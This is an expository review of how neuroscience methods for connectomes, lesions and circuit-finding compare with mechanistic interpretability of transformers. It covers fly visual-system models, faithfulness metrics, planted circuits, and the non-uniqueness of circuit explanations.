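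Researchers have since begun to map these influences too. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene expression data to work out which neurons could signal to which others through monoamines such as serotonin. The network is star-shaped, with a few hubs signalling to many other neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped neuropeptide signalling in the same worm. In the fly, *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) mapped the targets of the hormones and neuromodulators that control a developing pupa's movements. These targets formed a hierarchy of layers. But a map of possible targets does not show how much of a neuromodulator is present at a given moment.

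Attention has a loosely similar effect in a transformer, but a researcher who has the weights and the text can calculate every attention pattern exactly.

### From a fly's wiring to its vision

Fly connectomes are far larger than the worm's. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that contains 176,422 neurons and about 25.9 million connected pairs.

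Some neuroscientists read wiring diagrams much as Olah and colleagues read InceptionV1. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used connectivity to predict the receptive fields of six cell types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain behind each eye. The wiring suggested that these cells respond to the local orientation of a stimulus, and that later neurons combine these orientations. Recordings from the cells are needed to test these predictions.

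Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model with the fly's wiring and used training to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out. The model covers 64 cell types in the circuits for detecting motion. Each facet of the eye has a column of neurons with the same cell types, so the researchers treated the columns as exact copies, just as a convolutional network reuses the same weights across an image. The model has 721 columns, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

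In slightly simplified form, each neuron's voltage V changes according to

τ × dV/dt = −V + V_rest + sum over inputs of (sign × strength × number of synapses × max(0, V_input))

The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage changes, and V_rest is the voltage to which it returns without input. Photoreceptors also receive light from the image. The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and other data supply the signs. For a given pair of cell types, ten synapses have exactly twice the effect of five. Training has to find only 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths, or 734 numbers in all. (One large cell type counts as two because its two parts behave separately.)

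The researchers trained 50 such models to estimate the direction and speed of movement across scenes from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small second network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate, but it received only their activity at that moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers never fit the models to recordings from flies.

They compared the ten best models with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Experiments had shown whether 32 cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells feeding them do not prefer any direction. They got some details wrong. In the best-performing group, for example, a cell type called Tm4 responded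 to a brief flash with the opposite sign from the real cell.

A cell called T4c responds most strongly to upward motion because of the timing of its inputs. In the model, it receives fast excitation from the column at its centre and slower inhibition from a column above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one column to the next and that the inhibition arrives with a 50-millisecond delay. An edge moving up crosses the centre first, so excitation arrives immediately and inhibition only 100 milliseconds later, and the cell responds. An edge moving down crosses the upper column first, so the delayed inhibition arrives at the same time as the excitation from the centre and cancels it. This mechanism in the model agrees with recordings from flies. The model also predicts that T4 cells with the same preferred direction excite one another.

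Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the comparison with less information. Models with the full connectome but random values for the other parameters predicted responses to brightening and darkening, but predicted direction selectivity poorly. Training on the task didn't make up for a map that recorded only which cell types connect. Models given the connections between individual cells, but not their synapse counts, could predict that a cell was selective for direction, but not which direction it preferred. The successes therefore depend on both the detailed wiring and a good guess about what the circuit is for, and for many brain regions nobody can make that guess with much confidence.

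### What the wiring leaves open

The 50 models had the same wiring and the same task, but they did not all end up with the same solution. T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others and no direction in the rest. The upward group, which matches real flies, had the lowest average error (5.297), but the downward group's error was only slightly higher (5.316). In the downward models, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped roles, so the one that should respond to brightening responded to darkening and the other did the reverse.

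Beiran and Litwin-Kumar developed a theory of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used a "teacher" network as a stand-in for a brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student is given the teacher's wiring but not its other parameters. They found that the wiring often does not determine the network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task.

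A chain of three neurons, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. Suppose that A has an activity of 1 and C must reach 6. If the connection from A to B has a strength of 2 and the connection from B to C has a strength of 3, B has an activity of 2 and C reaches 6. With strengths of 6 and 1, C still reaches 6, but B's activity is also 6. The wiring diagram and the task are the same in both cases, but a single recording from B would distinguish them.

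Recording from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity in the theory's larger networks too. The abstract of a talk on this work, on the seminar site World Wide (2024), adds that the theory can identify which neurons are most useful to record. Similarly, in the fly, once Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models with the correct direction for T4c, the two inhibitory cell types were correct as well. In the mouse, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, supplement wiring data with measured properties of synapses and cells and with large-scale recordings to build a trainable model of visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons.

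A wiring diagram also constrains a network's activity more when the wiring is sparse, because there are fewer connection strengths to guess. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain, gave a second network only its wiring diagram, and trained the second network on the same digits. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 per cent, this fell to 0.38. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Sparse weights helped in a different way in the transformers of Gao and colleagues, where they made circuits easier for people to read.

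Other results show that some properties of a network hardly depend on its exact wiring. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) shows that, under very general assumptions about neurons, any feedforward network, however deep, has an equivalent only two layers deep that performs exactly the same computation. Depth alone therefore can't show what a network is unable to compute unless researchers know more about its neurons. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates the wiring of a fly larva without fitting any parameters. Almost any rewiring that preserved each neuron's number of connections and their weights gave the same overall gain and the same complexity of activity. The exact wiring did affect where an input travelled and which neurons dominated the main patterns of activity. A connectome should therefore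 be more useful for tracing a signal's route than for explaining overall gain or complexity.

### Circuit-finding methods on the fly model

The fly model is a useful test for methods developed on language models because its parts have biological names and it is small enough for a researcher to remove every type of connection in turn. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) did this for all 604 connection classes, each covering every connection from one cell type to another. The experiments used ten of the 50 released models and tested two behaviours, the response to steadily moving stripes and the reversed response to stripes that swap black and white as they move.

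Dhawan then compared the measured effects with estimates from edge attribution patching, the gradient method that Syed and colleagues introduced for language models. As with attention heads, the replacement for a connection's signal can be zero or an average, here taken over other movies. If w is the connection's strength, r the replacement signal, x the input to the receiving neurons and M the behaviour, the two estimates are

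effect of replacing with zero ≈ w × ∂M/∂w

effect of replacing with r ≈ w × ∂M/∂w − r × ∂M/∂x

Replacing signals with zero rather than with their averages can change which connection appears to matter more. In an example with invented numbers, connection 1 carries a signal of 5 on the test movie and 4 on average, while connection 2 carries 2 on the test movie and 0 on average. If each unit of signal changes the behaviour by 0.2, replacing the signals with zero gives effects of 1.0 for connection 1 and 0.4 for connection 2. Replacing them with their averages gives 0.2 and 0.4, so connection 2 now has the larger effect.

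Dhawan found a large difference of this kind. When the experiment replaced signals with averages over other movies, estimates designed for that replacement had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, while estimates designed for replacement with zero had a mean correlation of only 0.126. The zero-based estimates reached about 0.89 when the experiment also used zero, so the low correlation came from the mismatch in replacements rather than from the method itself.

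The mismatch did much less damage to the search for the most important connections. When one of the 20 connections with the largest measured effects was compared with one of the others, the matched estimates ranked the top-20 connection higher 97.0 per cent of the time, and the mismatched estimates 93.3 per cent. Even the matched estimates' own top 20 included only about 13 of the true top 20. Some mismatch is therefore tolerable for making a shortlist, but not for estimating how much each connection matters.

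Integrated gradients improved edge attribution patching in language models, but did worse than the simpler method here. Their matched estimates had correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviours, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the simpler method. This may be partly because Dhawan's version changed all the connections together along its path, while the experiment changed them one at a time.

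Knowing the exact effect of every connection was not enough to find a small circuit. Dhawan looked for sets of connections that could reproduce the full model's response to at least six of eight test clips with all other connections set to zero. Adding connections in order of measured effect required a median of 320 of the 604 connections. A step-by-step search for a better combination found no set of 60 or fewer in any of the ten models.

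When Dhawan replaced the missing signals with their averages over the same clip shown to the model, small circuits appeared, and a median of 4.5 connections was enough in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the eye to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, so the part of the network meant to be silenced still supplied the answer. Circuit researchers who use average activations therefore need to check that the average contains no information about the input. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in GPT-2 small by averaging over sentences with unrelated names.

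### Fifty models with different circuits

Dhawan next searched for groups of cell types that preserve the direction tuning of T4 and T5. With only the 32 cell types of the standard pathway into these cells active, at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept their tuning in just four of the 50 models. Random sets of the same size did much worse, and almost always preserved tuning in none of the subtypes. A search that started from 21 core types and added up to 15 more succeeded in 25 models. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 solutions, but many of the other types differed between solutions.

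Some of these circuits were also less faithful to the full model than they seemed. Dhawan tested six successful circuits by requiring both the strength and the direction of each subtype's response to stay close to the full model's, and only two still passed.

The importance of T4 and T5 varied between models. Silencing both cell types reduced the score to two or fewer of the eight clips in 40 models, but two models still handled six. Silencing these cells also removes eight of the 34 inputs to the network that reads out the motion, so the experiment does not completely isolate the circuit.

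The comparison with real flies was also mixed. Across all 50 models, the preferred directions of T4 and T5 subtypes fell within 45 degrees of those in real flies in 190 of 400 cases, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. The ten top-ranked models did better, with 51 of 80. This is consistent with Lappalainen and colleagues, who focused on their best models and reported that these had more realistic tuning. But Dhawan cites work by Karaneen and colleagues (2026), who retrained sets of these models and found that similar performance on the task did not reliably identify the ones whose tuning matched experiments.

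Dhawan also trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same task, giving them 300 milliseconds of video at a time. When a moving pattern swapped light and dark at each step, both kinds of network sometimes got the direction of motion backwards, an illusion that flies also experience. Neither kind reproduced another illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated gradients. Of the 50 fly models, three responded correctly to one orientation of the gradients, three others to the other orientation, and none to both. The shared illusion is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because networks without the fly's wiring show it too.

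All these circuits come from simulations with fixed wiring and simplified neurons. A circuit found in one model is a hypothesis about the fly, and its absence from the others is a reason to test it before accepting it. Physiologists had seen the same variety in real nervous systems, such as the one that controls a crab's stomach.

### How few neurons are enough to walk?

A connectome lists an animal's neurons but doesn't show how many of them a particular behaviour needs. One proposal is that the fly's brain divides into small, nearly separate circuits. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a linear model of the wiring to predict that stimulating one such circuit has little effect on neurons outside it. Experiments have not yet tested this prediction across the brain.

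Mahdavi and colleagues studied a more specific case. Pugliese and colleagues had simulated 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, which produce a walking rhythm when the experimenter stimulates one neuron descending from the brain. They had pruned this model to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons that the procedure had to keep, and only three interneurons between them.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the small circuit with 32 new random draws of the model's unknown parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the rhythm fell by an average of 0.017, and all 32 runs still passed the original test for walking. Removing any one of the three interneurons reduced the quality by 0.912, and every run failed. Replacing one with its counterpart from the other side of the body had the same effect as removing it. Adding 73 random neurons made little difference.

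They measure how two neurons depend on each other by comparing the damage from removing each alone with the damage from removing both:

interaction = damage(neither) + damage(both) − damage(first) − damage(second)

For two of the three interneurons, this is 0.017 + 0.912 − 0.912 − 0.912 ≈ −0.9. The negative value means that removing the second neuron does no further harm, because removing the first has already stopped the rhythm. Two neurons that can fill in for each other, as the name mover heads and their backups do in GPT-2 small, would give a positive value.

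The 148-neuron answer depends on what counts as success. In one of the 32 runs, the quality fell by 0.332, and adding a fourth interneuron reduced this worst-case drop to 0.004. Mahdavi and colleagues report that the small circuit also loses the full model's ability to change the frequency of its rhythm as stimulation gets stronger or weaker. When they varied the task, their best solutions had 155 neurons for one version and 149 for the other. Apart from the neurons that had to be kept, the two solutions used 11 different neurons in total, only three of which appeared in both. A circuit for "walking" is therefore a circuit for one measure of walking at one level of accuracy, much as the circuits in GPT-2 small depend on the test sentences and the chosen score.

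The results are much less precise on the full map of 176,422 neurons. The sensory and motor neurons alone could not perform the chosen task. Adding 93 others gave a solution that met the criterion, but only because it allowed an average loss of up to 0.47. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all their results are about simulations and do not show which neurons a living fly needs.

### A connectome of attention heads

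Neuroscientists have also developed ways to study a whole network before choosing a behaviour to explain. They compare its structural connectivity, meaning the physical pathways between brain regions, with its functional connectivity, meaning which regions tend to be active together. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, apply this approach to language models, with attention heads in place of brain regions. They measure the structural connection from head A to a later head B as

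strength(A → B) = ‖W_OV^A W_QK^B‖ + ‖W_OV^A (W_QK^B)ᵀ‖ + ‖W_OV^A W_OV^B‖

Each pair of bars denotes the size of a matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The three terms measure how strongly A's output can affect B's queries, keys and values, the three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues described. To measure functional connectivity, Li and colleagues record the size of each head's output at every token in a varied collection of text. They then calculate how closely these sizes rise and fall together, after adjusting for the overall size of the residual stream.

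Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already assigned 26 heads to roles in choosing the right name. Without using those roles, they sorted all 144 heads into groups that tend to be active together. On average, 81 to 85 per cent of the 26 heads fell into the main group for their role, compared with 70 per cent in a network with random weights. A stricter measure, with a maximum of 1, also takes into account whether different roles fall into different groups. On this measure, GPT-2 small scored 0.37 to 0.41 and the random network scored 0.05. The groups therefore contain some information about the circuit, but not enough to work it out.

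The structural map poorly predicted which heads were active together. The correlation between structural and functional connectivity was −0.03 across all of GPT-2 small. It was 0.00 in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, and 0.075 in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher in some parts of the networks, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small and 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M.

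These low figures partly reflect crude measurements. The structural measure includes outputs that a head could produce but never does. Interference weights between transcoder features cause a similar problem. The functional measure records the size of a head's output but ignores its direction, which carries most of the information the head passes on. Two heads can also be active together because both respond to the same earlier signal. Neuroscientists face a related problem when they try to infer wiring from recordings. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) uses simulated neurons, whose true wiring is known, and warns that the inferred connections may change with a network's activity even when its wiring stays the same.

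The contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M shows that the number of layers and heads does not determine how a model organises them. It does not isolate the effect of training data, because the models also differ in position encoding, tokenisation and training procedure. Li and colleagues leave out the MLPs and present their maps as a way to suggest circuits to test in patching experiments. They describe the analogy with the brain as purely methodological.

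## Do the methods find the right circuit where the answer is known, and is there only one?

Neuroscientists can rarely check their methods against a right answer, because nobody knows in enough detail how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied these methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal, and recorded every transistor while the processor started each game.

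An engineering student can explain this chip at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this description the methods would recover.

### Lesions, tuning curves and wiring on a chip

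The lesion study disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A further 186 each stopped exactly one game when disabled. No transistor on the chip is dedicated to a single game, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of these 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They belong to adders and other general-purpose parts, and the result would probably change with a different set of games.

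The tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the game had last drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak, although the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the brightness did.

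The wiring analysis used an algorithm that sorts neurons into cell types by their connections. On one region of the chip, it found sensible groups, such as transistors that store a value, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Jonas and Kording also used recordings alone to estimate which regions influence one another. Their method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly identified the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

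Several of these findings were true, but Jonas and Kording judged that none came close to explaining how the chip processes information. Knowing that a part is necessary, or what its activity correlates with, does not reveal what operation it performs or how the operations fit together. They already had all the data, so collecting more would not have helped. They still considered the wiring map useful, since the simulation depended on it. They also warned against generalising from a processor to a brain, but saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

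Their study was inspired by *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), an essay in which a cell biologist imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They buy many working radios, classify the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stop the music. With a full catalogue of parts and connections, they can replace a component that has visibly burnt out. But they will probably fail if several components are out of tune, because the settings do not show in the components' appearance or connections. Lazebnik argued that an engineer succeeds because a circuit diagram gives the value of every component in a standard, quantitative notation, and that biology lacked such a notation.

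### How far the lesson carries over

Circuit researchers start with something closer to the engineer's diagram, since a network's weights are its components' exact values. Patching also gives them some of what Jonas and Kording wished for. It comes closer to isolating a single computation by comparing two texts that differ in one respect. The processor study could not isolate one because starting a game uses many at once. Jonas and Kording also suggested that scientists understand a part when they can replace it with a synthetic one. The handwritten curve detectors for InceptionV1 nearly met that standard, at least for drawn curves.

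The warning about lesions still applies, because an attention head that matters for choosing between "Mary" and "John" may be doing something more general, as the chip's adders do. Wang and colleagues partly dealt with this by checking that their name mover heads copy names in general. Ranking heads only by the effect of removing them doesn't include such a check.

Complete access to a system does not guarantee a correct explanation of it, as Jonas and Kording's study showed. The fairest test of circuit-finding methods is therefore to run them on transformers whose circuits people chose in advance.

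### Planted circuits

Researchers have two main ways to build a model with a known circuit. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It produced some of the toy models in which ACDC recovered the whole circuit. Compiled weights differ from those of a trained network, so Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of models, each trained to match a given program's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

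In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues used the second approach to train a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. A circuit-finding method gives every edge in the model a score. They graded each method by the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the known circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5. If two edges in the circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and three edges outside it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the edge in the circuit scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the grade is 0.83.

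The table shows these grades next to the same methods' results on GPT-2 small, measured by how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing signals with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
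| EAP, replacing signals from a second text | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The best methods find much of the planted circuit, which is better than the neuroscience methods did on the chip. But the methods rank differently in the two columns. Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worst on the planted circuit, where it ranked the true edges below the others more often than not. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors without any intervention, did poorly on faithfulness but equalled one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit.

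Part of this disagreement may be noise. The planted column comes from a single model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The handicaps that may explain exact patching's poor score on Qwen-2.5, such as having fewer examples, may apply here too. Even so, we can't reliably tell whether a method finds the right circuits from how well it finds faithful ones.

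Recent progress has mostly been in faithfulness. The new entries in the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe have no scores for the planted circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tests a newer method on twelve combinations of model and task from the same benchmark, but these also use ordinary models without a known answer. Its circuits were on average about 0.24 away from a faithfulness of 1, against about 0.92 for a rival method whose circuits often overshot the full model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, by contrast, counts wrong edges directly on 16 planted circuits. Its regression method only observes activations, yet its circuits were about as accurate as those from gradient methods. Observation can therefore recover which parts influence which, at least in these small models, but this doesn't establish what each part computes.

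### A score that depends on the replacement

Faithfulness itself changes with the way researchers switch off the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer branches
- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
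- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Each published study in its comparison differs from the others in at least one of these choices, so a faithfulness of 87 per cent in one paper may not be comparable with 87 per cent in another. These choices can even change the task. *MIB* points out that replacing a name in the sentence with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it to the random name.

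A score could vary in this way and still be useful if it reliably picked the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), using four published circuits in language models and ten planted ones from InterpBench. They made rival circuits of the same size by replacing some of each circuit's parts with parts from outside it. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts. On another set, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except on the greater-than task, where they counted correct answers. A misranking occurs when the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the second measure.

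The table gives the percentage of pairs of rival circuits that faithfulness misranked, depending on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit.

| Task | Signals from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

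When signals were replaced with zeros, picking the more faithful of two greater-than circuits was right only about half the time. Misranking was also common among circuits found by search programs. Geng and colleagues report misranking rates between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent for four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, on the same four tasks when the replacement signals came from another prompt.

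The second measure itself uses signals from another prompt, so the high rates for zeros show that the two kinds of replacement disagree, but not that zeros are the wrong choice. When both measures used signals from another prompt, most misrankings were minor. The median loss was 1 percentage point, and the loss was at least 5 points in 333 of 2,879 misrankings.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals were disturbing the parts they had kept. To test this, they restored the full model's own signals on some connections outside the circuits in 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Because the search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, the result shows that the replacements contributed to the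 error, but it doesn't identify which signals a circuit needs in normal use. Sudden silencing may have caused a similar problem in the zebra finch.

Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests to check whether six circuits from earlier research preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while those they had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the published circuit for choosing names gave the full model's answer 99 per cent of the time, but the one for Python documentation did so only 34 per cent. Built-in circuits therefore seem to be an easier test than the learned circuits researchers most want to find.

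A circuit that agrees perfectly with the full model is not necessarily the planted one. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG found between 25 and 30 different circuits that were the same size as the planted circuit and agreed with the full model on almost every test prompt. On six of those tasks, the planted circuit scored slightly lower than the others.

### Two circuits in one small network

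A network with two inputs and four neurons shows how several circuits can pass the same test. Its task is exclusive-or (XOR), which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, suppose that

A₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

A₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

B₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

output = A₁ + A₂ + 3B₁ − 2B₂

and that the network answers yes if the output is above 0.5.

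| x₁, x₂ | A₁, A₂ | B₁, B₂ | A₁ + A₂ | 3B₁ − 2B₂ | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who sets the B neurons to zero finds that the A neurons, which check whether either input is on without the other, give every answer correctly. A second researcher who sets the A neurons to zero finds that the B neurons also give every answer correctly. The two circuits are the same size and share no neurons.

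The B circuit itself has two interpretations that fit all four rows of the table. In the first, B₁ counts as "on" at 1 or above and B₂ only at 3. B₁ then means "at least one input", B₂ means "both inputs", and the answer is yes when B₁ is on and B₂ is off. In the second, B₁ counts as on only at 2 and B₂ at 1 or above. The neurons swap meanings, and the answer is yes when B₂ is on and B₁ is off.

More experiments resolve both ambiguities. Removing either the A neurons or the B neurons from the full network leaves its answers unchanged, so neither circuit is the whole mechanism. This is the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. To choose between the interpretations of the B circuit, a researcher can run it on the input 0, 1 and replace B₁'s activation with 2, its value when both inputs are on. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, so the answer is still yes. This fits the first interpretation,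 under which B₁ was already on. It rules out the second, under which the replacement switches B₁ on and should change the answer to no.

### Counting the explanations of a trained network

The right circuit can be much harder to identify in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its answers perfectly with everything else removed. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates so that the labels were consistent with the neurons' activations and with each other. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

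They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with a causal test like the one that settled the B circuit. They tried two of the 56 formulas for XOR that their method could generate, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Causal tests can therefore reject some explanations and still leave many that pass.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, though they examined only its last few layers.

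These totals overstate the number of competing explanations, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and a circuit does not have to be minimal to count. The labelling also treats every neuron as either on or off. In the four-neuron example, the puzzle about B₁ disappears if a researcher describes B₁ as the number of inputs that are on. But the finding that two different algorithms pass the same causal test in one network is more serious, and neither near-duplicate circuits nor on–off labels obviously account for it.

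### The same rhythm from different neurons

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures or parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Their best-known example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying synapse strengths and cell properties. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

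The crab model raises a slightly different problem from the one Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network, where they knew every weight and still had many explanations to choose from. Each version of the crab model has one definite set of synapses and cell properties, which an experimenter could in principle measure. The closest artificial counterpart to these versions is a set of separately trained networks, such as the 50 fly models that shared a wiring diagram but often differed in direction tuning. If two versions of one small circuit can produce the same rhythm in different ways, similar behaviour in a brain and a transformer is very weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

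### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in stricter causal standards, which would require an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. The four-neuron example shows why this could help, since the A circuit seems complete only if we ignore what the B neurons are doing.

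Uniqueness may also matter less for some purposes than for others. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that finds where a network stores a given variable. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions can act through a pathway the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. That reply is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's output, but not for someone comparing the model with a brain, who needs to know which mechanism the model actually uses.

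Another response is that some competing explanations may be the same explanation in different forms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so they estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. With two such comparisons in each of n rounds, and s the number of times the model's own variant is at least as close,

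congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models use the same method, the variant should win about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is close to 1. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on a case where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models that used the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected the broader difference in approach.

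On the Mary-and-John task, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and that Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI, share another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the test with known programs, because the two families differ in many ways besides their circuits, and any of those differences could make their activations less alike. The variants also depended on the circuits identified in the earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva altered only components outside them. The method compares one model with another, so it could help show that a small model and a large one work alike, but it would not help researchers choose between the two algorithms that both passed the causal test in a single XOR network.

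## Are small circuits the right level at which to explain a network?

When several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, researchers can test each one more strictly. They can also ask whether parts and connections are the right things to describe. Neuroscientists have argued about that question for half a century.

### The case for starting small

Olah and colleagues defended small circuits as a way to make interpretability testable. In 2020 the field had not agreed on what to study or what counted as evidence, which reminded them of Thomas Kuhn's description of a science without a paradigm. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to measure whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, that experiments must be able to prove a claim false. A claim about a dozen neurons can meet this standard, but claims about a whole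 network rarely do, because it is hard to say anything both precise and true about such a complicated object.

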